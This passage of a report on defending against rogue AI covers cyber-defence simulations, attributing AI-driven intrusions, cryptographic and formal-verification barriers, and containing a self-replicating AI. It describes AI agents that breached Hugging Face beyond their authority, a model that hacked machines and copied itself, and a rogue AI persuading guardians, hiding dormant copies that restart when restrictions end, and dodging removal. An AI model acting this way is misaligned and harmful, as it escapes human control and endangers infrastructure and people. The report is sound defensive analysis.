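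Connecting weak signals from different machines over several days takes memory and often broad knowledge, which is why Hugging Face used a language model for it. The model only has to rank the alarms, while simple rules immediately trigger minor, reversible steps, such as asking a user to log in again. Disconnecting a control centre can wait for stronger evidence or a person's approval, unless the attack is so fast that waiting would be worse.

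### Defending a simulated network

In the CAGE Challenges, contestants submit programs that defend a simulated network and have to weigh outages against intrusions. The contests come from the Technical Cooperation Program, a defense research partnership of five English-speaking countries. Most of the programs are small, narrow systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The first two challenges used a small company network and the third used a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). CAGE 4 has a larger company network and a team of defending agents that can exchange only limited information.

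*Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the team that won the first challenge trained one policy against an attacker called BLine, another against one called Meander, and a third only to choose between those two policies. This design can work well when the attacker resembles BLine or Meander, but it has no policy for any other kind of attacker.

Rice and colleagues studied how a change in the attacker's tactics affects defenders in CAGE 4. They tested the two defenders whose trained versions are public, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, in 100 simulated episodes of 500 steps each. A defender loses points when users cannot work, when services are unavailable and when the attacker does damage, so a perfect score is zero. The researchers then replaced the standard attacker with one that concentrates on doing damage.

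| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against the damage-focused attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points against the new attacker, even though it had no new techniques. It only chose its existing actions with different probabilities and returned more often to machines it already controlled. Any defender would have lost some of those extra points, because this attacker spends more of its time on the actions that make defenders lose points.

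Much of the loss was avoidable, however. Rice and colleagues added a supervisor that knew exactly which machines the attacker controlled and followed a simple rule of ordering the defenders to restore them. This recovered about 67 percent of the extra loss for KEEP and 59 percent for H-MARL Expert. The rule has no general intelligence and doesn't try to guess the attacker's plan, so the main thing the two defenders lacked was accurate information about where the attacker was. No real defender has such perfect information, and getting closer to it may itself take broad competence. Even so, the result favours using that competence for detection and leaving the response to a simple system.

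Some of the supervisor's orders also never took effect, because the simulator silently discards an order to an agent that is still busy with an earlier one. When the supervisor didn't wait, only 61 percent of its orders took effect with KEEP and 36 percent with H-MARL Expert. Waiting until each agent was free raised the scores against the damage-focused attacker by 173 and 316 points, respectively. Discarding orders this way is a peculiarity of the simulator, but people who supervise a real automated defense would also need to know whether their orders had taken effect.

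Needless responses lowered scores in CAGE 4, as they did in the Cyber Grand Challenge. CAGE 4 deducts one point for each order to restore a machine. Only 46 percent of KEEP's restorations were correct by its builders' own criterion. H-MARL Expert beat KEEP by about 51 points against the standard attacker, mainly because it restored fewer machines, which accounted for 40 of those points.

Small differences between scores in these contests mean little. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its published procedure and got average scores from −317 to −190, a wider range than the gap between the two defenders. They also know of no company whose live network uses a response policy trained by reinforcement learning. The playbooks in use today are simpler than the programs in the contests.

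Language models are an obvious alternative to these small defenders because they can read an unfamiliar alert and explain their choice. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) was the first work to put both kinds of agent into CAGE 4, and it examined how the language models reasoned about their actions. A small trained policy needs far less computing power per decision, but its skill comes entirely from the situations it was trained on.

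*Ask the Expert* (2026) combines the two in the simulated 13-machine company network from the first two challenges. A broad language model suggests suitable actions for each machine from a short list, such as analysing it, removing malicious software or restoring it. The small defender earns a bonus when its choice matches a suggestion, but it chooses every action itself, so the language model contributes knowledge without controlling the network. This division of labour is promising for a bounded defence, but the experiment used only the same two simulated attackers, BLine and Meander, so it is a weak test of how the combination would handle new tactics.

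Every attacker in these simulations also chooses from a fixed list of actions. They cannot phone an employee, as the agent does at the utility, or decide that another company would be an easier target. The sixfold loss came from a change of emphasis among known actions, and a general agent could take actions that aren't on the list. A defender trained only in a simulator would therefore need support from other detectors and people ready to take over.

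### Finding out who is attacking

A utility can disconnect an infected machine without knowing who infected it, but a government would find it harder to choose a sanction, a military response or a diplomatic partner without that knowledge. RAND, a US research organization, studied this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) reports the results. In each run, 11 to 14 participants, including analysts and current and former officials, played senior members of the US National Security Council.

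In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through the world's networks and have begun to take over factories.

Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. A country can hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation, so participants asked for a way to analyse and attribute AI attacks quickly, possibly with help from AI companies.

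They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down everything. They wanted a list of systems to disconnect first, a plan for selective shutdowns, and agreements with the systems' owners, none of which requires a general AI.

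Four discussions of an invented crisis can show what officials would want to know, but not which responses would work. The scenario also told participants the cause after a week. The real attack on Hugging Face took about as long to attribute, and was attributed partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel exposed credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realized that its own agents were the intruders. A rogue AI running on rented servers would have no developer to check its logs and contact the victim.

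Newer decoys can help identify which model an intruding agent runs on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require a visitor to write something, such as an explanation of a proposed change, before handing over what looks like a valuable password. Models differ in their wording and organization, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models. Using this comparison and any name the agent gave for itself, the researchers identified the correct model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. They also tested how the software surrounding the model handled delays and commands, and identified the correct program out of four in 92 percent of runs. Six models that were told to give a false name could still be identified to some extent from their writing.

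The method depends on having samples of the model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so an outside defender would have had no samples to compare. Identifying the model also doesn't establish who is responsible, because a criminal, a government or nobody at all may be directing it. But it could help investigators work out which company to call first, which might have saved several days in July.

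### When the intruder takes over the defender's tools

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. According to the company's account, summarized in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its digital wallets. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance then rebuilt systems and revoked access credentials connected with the affected engineers. Binance said it had replaced 98 percent of the affected assets by the end of the month.

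The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's own AI. The other steps needed no AI. The FBI blames North Korean hackers, so the theft is not a case of a rogue AI, but a rogue AI could exploit the same opportunity. As in the attack on the utility, the intruders both deceived employees and took technical steps, so a detector that watched for only one of these would have missed the other.

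Defenders have a reason to limit even a loyal AI, because an intruder could take it over or mislead it. A defender AI with administrator access to every machine would be extremely valuable to such an intruder. A triage model is particularly exposed because the logs it reads include text that the intruder wrote. If it can only read copies of the logs and rank alarms, an intruder who controls it gains information and can distort the ranking. That is serious, but other detectors still work. If it can also lock accounts, the intruder can lock out the security team. An intruder who takes over the rule that connects a decoy to a firewall can do little more than block addresses, and an administrator can reverse that by hand.

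## Hardening systems with proofs, cryptography and physical barriers

Some defenses make no judgment about who is attacking or why, so they give an intruder nothing to take over or mislead. If no cable or radio link connects a power station's controls to the internet, no attacker, however clever, can reach them that way. Such a barrier is simpler than any narrow AI, and it is the best example in favor of using simple defenses against a general agent. In Ashby's terms, it removes a whole class of attacks, so the defender needs no response to them.

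Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a RAND report from 2025, build a strategy on this idea. They start from things that even a superintelligence couldn't do, and look for limits in three areas:

- computation, since some calculations would take far longer than anyone has
- information, since nobody can recover a secret from data that contains no trace of it
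- physics, since acting on the world takes time, energy and equipment

They want each barrier to use up the attacker's time and resources and raise the chance that somebody notices the attack, but they don't promise a perfect defense.

Gruetzemacher extends this strategy by proposing that security engineers close off the attacks that are certain to work, so that a rogue AI has to rely on ones that may fail, such as persuading a person. For example, robots could have a hardware check that stops them from working unless they regularly receive a coded authorization from a site under human control. He thinks this uncertainty might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because it would make the plan harder to get right.

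### A secret message

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. In the example, AIvan becomes increasingly capable. At first it can find stored keys, and by the end it can invent new physics. Alice and Bob respond by taking their keys offline, shielding their equipment against stray radio signals and adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once.

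The one-time pad illustrates a limit of information. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the door code 2580, and they share the random key 4917. She adds the code and key digit by digit, drops any tens and sends 6497. Bob uses the key to reverse the addition and recovers the code. AIvan sees only 6497, which could stand for any four-digit code. If the code were 0000, the key would have been 6497, and that key was just as likely as the real one. More intelligence or computing power wouldn't help AIvan, because the intercepted number contains no information about the code.

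The pad protects a message only in transit, so AIvan can still read it on Bob's screen or talk him into revealing it. Alice and Bob must also exchange the key in advance, probably by hand. The pad doesn't show who sent a message, which matters more to a power utility than secrecy. Related one-time codes let a switch check the sender and reject forged commands. Even a forger with unlimited computing power can only guess at a valid code, with very little chance of being right. But an intruder who controls the computer that issues the commands can send ones that the switch will accept.

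Most practical cryptography uses short keys and depends on limits of computation, which are less certain. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that results about computational difficulty mostly concern methods that solve every case of a problem, including very large ones. An attacker needs to solve only one case, which may have some regularity that makes it easy. The objection is sound, and it is even stronger for encryption, since nobody has proved that the problems behind today's methods are hard at all. People trust these methods because many experts have tried to break them and failed.

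### Two cryptographic results from 2026

An attack found with AI weakened that kind of trust. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without noticing the weakness.

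The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

In September 2026, AI agents twice helped break the public record for factoring RSA numbers. RSA is a widely used cryptographic method that depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into its two primes. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reports that the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. Weis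 said many organizations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys.

A rough formula for the work that the best known method for ordinary computers needs to factor a number N shows how far this is from breaking RSA in general:

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a large company could manage that. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. Faster chips and better software alone won't make up that difference soon, although a new mathematical method or a large quantum computer might.

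Neither result broke well-chosen cryptography. HAWK was a candidate that nobody had deployed, and the other result broke a key of a size that experts had long considered too small. The HAWK result is still more worrying, because a rogue AI that found such a weakness in a deployed scheme would have no reason to publish it. Defenders can reduce this risk by having capable models attack new schemes before anyone relies on them, as happened with HAWK. They can also combine two methods based on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to break both.

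### Several guardians instead of one

Better cryptography makes it more attractive to attack the people who hold the keys. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning ways around a security measure. They argue that trying to persuade key holders may fail and may expose the attacker, and that defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by dividing a secret among them.

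Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one guardian, and three guardians must all agree before a door opens. If the chances are independent, the AI succeeds with probability 0.3^3, or 2.7 percent. A system that needs only two of the three would still work when one guardian is ill, but the AI's chance would rise to about 22 percent.

The calculation depends heavily on the guardians deciding independently. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the AI finds an argument that works on everybody, such as a convincing fake emergency, while each guardian's overall chance of giving in remains 30 percent. All three then give in about 11 percent of the time, and adding more guardians can't reduce this below 10 percent. It would help more to choose guardians from different organizations, let them check facts through separate channels and add a time lock that nobody can open early.

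Reporting the AI's attempts matters as much as refusing them. If the AI could try fifty different groups of three guardians without consequences, it would succeed with at least one group about 75 percent of the time. If it approaches the guardians one by one, and half of those who refuse raise an alarm that ends the whole attempt, its overall chance of success is only about 5 percent, however many groups it tries.

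The 30 percent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for a superintelligence. In a few informal role-playing games, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and persuaded some of his human guards to release it, while others refused. It is hard to learn much from the games because the players kept the conversations private, but the results suggest that a single guardian is a weak barrier even against a person.

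### Proofs about software

Patching removes flaws one at a time, and nobody knows how many remain. Formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a proof can cover them all, while a fuzzer testing a billion per second would need about 585 years. If a program always checks that a position lies inside a list before reading from it, a short argument shows that it never reads outside the list, even when a superintelligence chooses the position. Drexler was referring to such software when he cited operating systems with proofs of security.

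The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, the part that must run with full privileges, and one of its main jobs is to keep the other programs apart. In seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds a "capability", an entry in the kernel's records that grants this particular right. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by the seL4 team, describes what the proofs establish:

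- The kernel's code does only what its specification allows.
- No component can ever gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it.
- No component can change another's data without permission. With stricter settings, it can't read the data either.

These guarantees cover a very small program. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) points out that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel and therefore outside the proof. But a small verified kernel can make a much larger system safer by confining the unverified parts.

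### The HACMS trials

DARPA tested this idea on drones, helicopters and other vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe how a red team of professional hackers attacked the vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the software. Fisher and her colleagues managed the program, so they had an interest in its success, but the test conditions favored the red team. The last row of the table comes from the seL4 team's account.

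| Target | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks, with all documents and source code | Serious flaws in every vehicle; they took over a quadcopter in flight |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, after 16 months | The same | They found no way in by radio |
| Quadcopter and Boeing's Little Bird helicopter, with unverified Linux software aboard | The same, plus administrator rights inside the Linux part | They destroyed the camera software but couldn't affect the flight |
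| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Hostile camera software, and a virus on a USB stick from maintenance | They disabled some subsystems, and the helicopter stayed safe |

According to DARPA, the program's managers were confident enough to hold the final test with pilots aboard. In 2021 DARPA also invited hackers at DEF CON to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot (2021), writing for the seL4 team, announced that the hackers had failed.

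Six weeks of failure by human hackers is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The proof is better evidence because it applies to every attacker. The trials mainly checked whether the proof's assumptions held in a real machine, but they did not test all of them, because physical access and attacks on the hardware were off limits. The proof also did not cover radio jamming, which could stop messages from reaching the vehicle.

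The most useful result for a power utility is that the helicopter kept most of its old software. Engineers first ran that software unchanged inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. They then split it into separate compartments and rewrote only the critical ones. The camera software still ran on ordinary Linux, which probably had many flaws, but an intruder there could only send false data to a component that checked it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that Boeing engineers who were not experts in verification did most of this work. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since begun to build seL4 into its mission software for aircraft.

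HACMS also gave the helicopter a verified geofence, a small program that overrides everything else if the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area. The geofence relies only on the aircraft's position, so it works the same way whether a hacker, a faulty sensor or a rogue AI is sending the aircraft off course. A similar program could protect a utility's turbines and transformers by blocking any command that would push them beyond safe limits.

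### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies only as far as its assumptions are true, and an attacker can look for one that isn't. There are four main gaps:

- The specification may be wrong. If a utility's rules let any operator switch off any line, a perfectly verified program will do so for a rogue AI that has an operator's password.
- The hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. The same applies to any unverified software in the system. Fisher and colleagues recount how a testing tool found 325 bugs in C compilers, which translate source code into machine code. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but only in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time turned up no wrong output from the verified part.
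- Timing can reveal secrets. A program that takes slightly longer when a secret digit is 1 gives the digit away to anyone with an accurate clock. The seL4 confidentiality proof doesn't cover such leaks.
- People can misuse access that they legitimately have, or hand it to someone else.

Proofs are still useful despite these limits. A utility that no longer has to worry about memory errors in its gateway can spend more effort on its rules, hardware and staff.

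### How far AI has reduced the cost

Until recently, proofs took too much labor to be practical for nearly all software. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that the seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and some 200,000 lines of proof scripts, though Fisher and colleagues put the proof scripts at 480,000 lines. The project took about 22 person-years, which Fisher and colleagues divide into two for designing and writing the kernel, eleven for the proof and nine for the tools. Donaldson notes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) that verifying the kernel again after the team added one feature took about a person-year.

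Language models have changed this quickly. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, published in March 2026, shows two reasoning models failing to prove a typical seL4 theorem. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) was giving whole theorems to Claude Code, which had no special preparation for proofs. Donaldson gave up most of his verification work years ago because it didn't scale, but he has returned to it. In his experience, the models of late 2025 were the turning point.

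The clearest result comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). The two researchers used AI agents to verify the 6,657-line kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days, including the time spent building their method. If they worked alone and full time, that was a little over half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4's proof and tools. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official processor model.

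The two projects aren't fully comparable. Unlike seL4's proof, the xv6 proof doesn't show that one program can't spy on another. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will ever produce an answer. The researchers also had to give the agents instructions about three times as long as their paper. Linux is thousands of times larger than xv6, and Donaldson cites evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. So AI has made it affordable to verify small, critical programs, but probably not whole operating systems yet.

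The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with 23 to 55 for seL4. No person has to read them, because a small conventional program checks every step. This makes writing proofs an unusually safe job for an AI that people don't fully trust. A misaligned model could hide a new flaw in a patch, but it can't get a false proof past a sound checker. It could still propose a specification that sounds strong but guarantees little, so people have to read the specification carefully. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes a similar point, that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust.

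### Proofs about AI and the physical world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to AI itself. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose running powerful AI only on hardware that can run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. They argue that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the task into three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI's actions against both.

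Andrew Dickson disagrees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, and that the dangers people care about most are too complex to model accurately. For example, engineers could plausibly prove that a DNA-printing machine's software rejects every sequence on a list of known dangers. But to prove that the machine will never print anything harmful, they would need a reliable model of the human body and of every possible pathogen, which nobody has.

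Dickson's objection is convincing against broad promises such as "this AI will cause no harm", but much weaker against the limited barriers that containment needs. A geofence requires a model of where the aircraft is, and the rule for a turbine requires a model of its speed and temperature. Engineers already have good models of both. They can use this approach to verify the small program between a general agent and the turbine, though not the agent's goals.

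### Air gaps, time and scale

The most obvious physical barrier is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from all outside networks. The Stuxnet worm crossed one in the years before 2010, probably on USB drives, and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by reaching their controls. Fisher and colleagues note that staff regularly connect to many supposedly air-gapped systems, often through USB sticks, to update the software. An insider can also carry a phone into a shielded room or give away a password. It seems rash to trust these measures against a superintelligence when human attackers have already beaten them.

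The usual reply is that people carried the worm across the gap, so the physical separation itself did not fail. Defenders can therefore treat every crossing as part of the barrier, for example by checking each update on a separate machine and requiring two people to install it. Where data only has to leave, they can use a one-way link with a light source at the sending end and a sensor at the receiving end, so that no signal can travel back. This reply is reasonable, but the barrier is then no longer absolute, because it depends on staff staying careful for decades.

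Time is a more serious problem. Engineers would have to test barriers repeatedly and thoroughly against an AI threat, and replacing equipment at thousands of sites could take years. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within months, most of this work would come too late. Cheaper proofs help with the software, but people would still have to replace equipment at substations in person. Many operators of critical infrastructure have also been slow to accept help with patching, so they may not welcome a more disruptive program.

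Hardening would also have to cover a daunting number of systems, because a rogue AI wouldn't need to defeat every barrier. It might frighten humanity into submission by killing even 1 percent of people, which it could try to do through weapons, pathogens, food, water or vehicles. It might also discover a technology that nobody has thought to guard against. Defenders could reduce the coverage problem, but not eliminate it, by starting with the relatively few systems that could cause deaths on that scale. Most of the measures would also help against human criminals and hostile states, which makes them easier to justify. Hardening can make particular systems very difficult to attack, but hardening the whole world in time depends on slow progress in AI and unusual political will.

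### Barriers at the power utility

In the attack on the power utility, hardening helps most at the fourth step, where the agent tries to reach the control equipment. A one-way link could send readings from the substations to the office without letting commands travel back, and a verified monitor at each site could refuse commands that would damage the machines. The agent could then control every computer in the office but still be unable to switch off a line. The monitor alone would not prevent every blackout, because a command to disconnect a healthy line may be safe for the equipment.

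At the first step, the utility could replace its remote login software with a small verified gateway. This would remove the kind of zero-day that the agent exploits, but the agent could still use a stolen password. At the second step, compartments like those in the helicopter would slow the agent's movement through the office computers. At the third step, the agent could still deceive an employee, but deceiving one would no longer be enough if access required approval from two people in different places.

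These barriers would stop engineers from sending commands from the office. During a storm they would have to drive to the substations, and customers would wait longer for their power. A utility might reasonably keep remote control of ordinary lines and use the strictest barriers only where a bad command could destroy equipment that takes months to replace.

The utility still can't reach the agent's spare copies, but the purchasing company might have prevented them with better barriers around the model's weights. Donaldson and his collaborators are working on something similar in Keystone, a project that aims to produce verified software for running language models. Once the weights have escaped, the copies can keep looking for a utility with weaker barriers.

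## Removing copies of a rogue AI that has spread

The agent in the power utility example rents servers for its spare copies, but it could also break into other people's computers and install copies there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* by giving a freely available model a single prompt. The model broke into another machine and started a working copy of itself there, which then attacked the next machine. The chain covered four machines on three continents in under three hours. The targets were deliberately easy and the researchers told the model where to find them, so a real network would be harder to spread through. But eradicating an AI that can spread like this means finding every copy, on machines that belong to many different owners.

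### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He looks only at measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, two of which are AI tools.

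"Digital vermin" are programs that copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up computing power on useless calculations, to leave less for the rogue AI. Vermeer credits the idea to his colleague Edward Geist. A "hunter/killer AI" would spread to the same computers, look for the rogue AI and delete it.

| | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs | Find the rogue AI and delete it |
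| Access | Must break into new systems and keep running there | The same |
| Contest with the rogue AI | Must change their own code enough to colonize unfamiliar systems and compete | Must disrupt, contain or delete an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power |
| Human control | Should ideally have a kill switch | Must stay under human control or share human goals |

Vermeer expects the hacking skills to be available, because a rogue AI that has spread this far must already have them. This assumes the rogue AI hasn't repaired the flaws in the systems it occupies. He treats the kill switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it.

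The hunter/killer AI may lose if it has less independence and agency than the rogue AI, but people may be unable to control it if it has as much. A second AI could supervise it, but the supervision might slow it down too much to win. Vermeer calls both designs "tool AI", but the label doesn't fit the hunter/killer well, because a program that changes its methods when an opponent resists is an agent, even if its only purpose is to delete the rogue AI.

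Defenders may have a large advantage in computing power. A rogue AI has to take computing power from scattered machines and overcome their defenses to keep it, while the AI hunting the rogue could use whole data centers. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits on the hunting AI, provided that more computing power makes it more capable. That seems plausible for finding flaws and planning, but more computing power doesn't give defenders access to a secured server in another country. They might therefore use the data centers mainly to design simple removal programs.

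### Earlier programs that removed other programs

The idea of sending one program to delete another is almost as old as computer networks. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that copied itself, and then wrote Reaper to move through the network and delete Creeper. Neither program seems to have done damage. But the network was tiny, and Creeper was not designed to hide.

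The Welchia worm did much more harm. In August 2003 another worm, Blaster, was spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, an unknown author released Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for new machines produced so much traffic that it overloaded networks, including the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004, but it had no effective limit on how much traffic it produced before then. For some organizations it was more disruptive than Blaster.

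Governments have since removed malware from private computers with far less damage. Mustang Panda, a hacking group backed by China, used malware called PlugX to control other people's machines. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found the group's control server in September 2023, and that French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024. The French and the FBI then used PlugX's own code to make it stop running and delete itself. According to the Justice Department, the FBI first tested that the commands wouldn't affect a computer's legitimate functions. The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under nine court warrants.

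In a similar operation in November 2026, US authorities removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized web domains that criminals had used with it, Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*. The authorities blamed Gootloader for attacks on at least 44 US victims with ransomware, which locks up data so that criminals can demand payment.

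The PlugX operation was careful partly because it was slow. The last warrant expired in January 2025, about 16 months after Sekoia found the server. Air and colleagues' models took only 30 to 60 minutes to make each new copy. Courts could approve a plan for removing a rogue AI in advance, but a US warrant would still not cover a server in Finland or India.

### How an AI differs from ordinary malware

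Creeper, Blaster and PlugX didn't resist removal. Blaster couldn't detect that Welchia was deleting it, and PlugX ran commands from whoever controlled its server. A rogue AI would have no reason to include a command that deletes it, and its copies wouldn't need a common server. It might also fix the flaw that a removal program uses to get in, or capture the program and study it.

Copies of an AI can also differ from one another. In Air and colleagues' experiments, the models transferred their files in several different ways and set up each copy with different folders and startup scripts. A removal program that looked for one arrangement would miss the others. The weights stay the same unless the AI alters them, so a scanner could recognize an exact copy. But the AI could defeat a simple scanner by encrypting the file or changing a few of its numbers.

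However, an AI is much larger than ordinary malware. The largest model that copied itself in the experiments had about 119 gigabytes of weights and ran on two expensive GPUs, while smaller models ran on one. Few computers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, so defenders looking for running copies have far fewer places to search than defenders against Blaster had. Running a large model also uses electricity and leaves traces, such as unusual GPU activity, though legitimate AI services leave similar traces. These advantages will shrink as capable models get smaller and more people buy GPUs.

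A stored copy is harder to find than a running one because it needs only disk space. The precedents are a poor guide to hunting an active AI that resists, but are more useful for removing inactive copies that defenders can identify.

### Containing first and eradicating later

Gruetzemacher separates containment from "threat neutralization", his term for eliminating the danger permanently. Containment targets the data centers, networks, electricity, robots and factories that an AI needs to operate. People can cut these off without finding every copy of the AI. Vermeer's tools can't cut them off quickly, so Gruetzemacher thinks the tools would be more useful after containment, when there is more time.

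A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much containment helps. If the number of copies would otherwise grow by a factor g each day, and defenders remove a share r of them, then:

copies tomorrow = copies today × g × (1 − r)

If the number of copies grows by a factor of g each day and defenders remove a fraction r of them daily, the number falls only if r is greater than 1 − 1/g. If the copies double every day, defenders must remove more than half of them each day. If network restrictions reduce growth to 10 percent a day, removing a little over 9 percent is enough. Starting with 10,000 copies and removing 60 percent a day, defenders would take about 41 days to reach a single copy without the restrictions and about 11 days with them.

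The last few copies matter most when people want to lift the restrictions. If the defenders have a 99.9 percent chance of removing each of 10,000 copies, ten survive on average. If the restrictions then end and the survivors double every day, there are more than 10,000 copies again ten days later. For a 95 percent chance that none survives, the chance of missing each copy would have to be no more than about one in 200,000.

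Surviving copies may also lie dormant and restart later. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many household devices before people contain it. It leaves behind a small program that reads the news and restarts the AI when the restrictions seem to be ending. The restarted AI would run slowly, but it could learn from its first failure. The plan would take long preparation and access to a huge number of devices, so today's agents probably couldn't do it. But a much simpler version, such as a forgotten backup on a rented server, would be enough to cause trouble.

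A quiet month is weak evidence of eradication because copies may be dormant. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them there until checks are complete. People could also replace the affected hardware or leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, but he doubts that they would accept either measure unless the damage had already been enormous. Containment could still work if dormant copies remain, since a copy that isn't running can't attack anyone. A copy that stays dormant for two years also falls two years behind the defenders' tools, and maintainers may have fixed the flaws it relied on.

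### Cutting off computing power, networks or electricity

Many containment measures need no AI at all. Gruetzemacher sorts them into three classes by how much harm they do to everyone else.

| Class | Examples against a rogue AI | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch systems more closely, isolate some of them, shut down one data center | Mostly local disruption |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centers, cut networks, disable robots | Severe economic damage, and possibly a collapse of supply chains |
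| 2 | Shut down electricity and production over wide areas | Loss of food, water and medical care, possibly for billions of people |

His rule is that people should use a measure only when the harm from the AI is roughly as great as the harm the measure would do. He would reserve Class 2 for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. Stocks of food and medicine, and backup power for hospitals, would therefore help with containment by reducing the harm a shutdown would do, so leaders could order one earlier.

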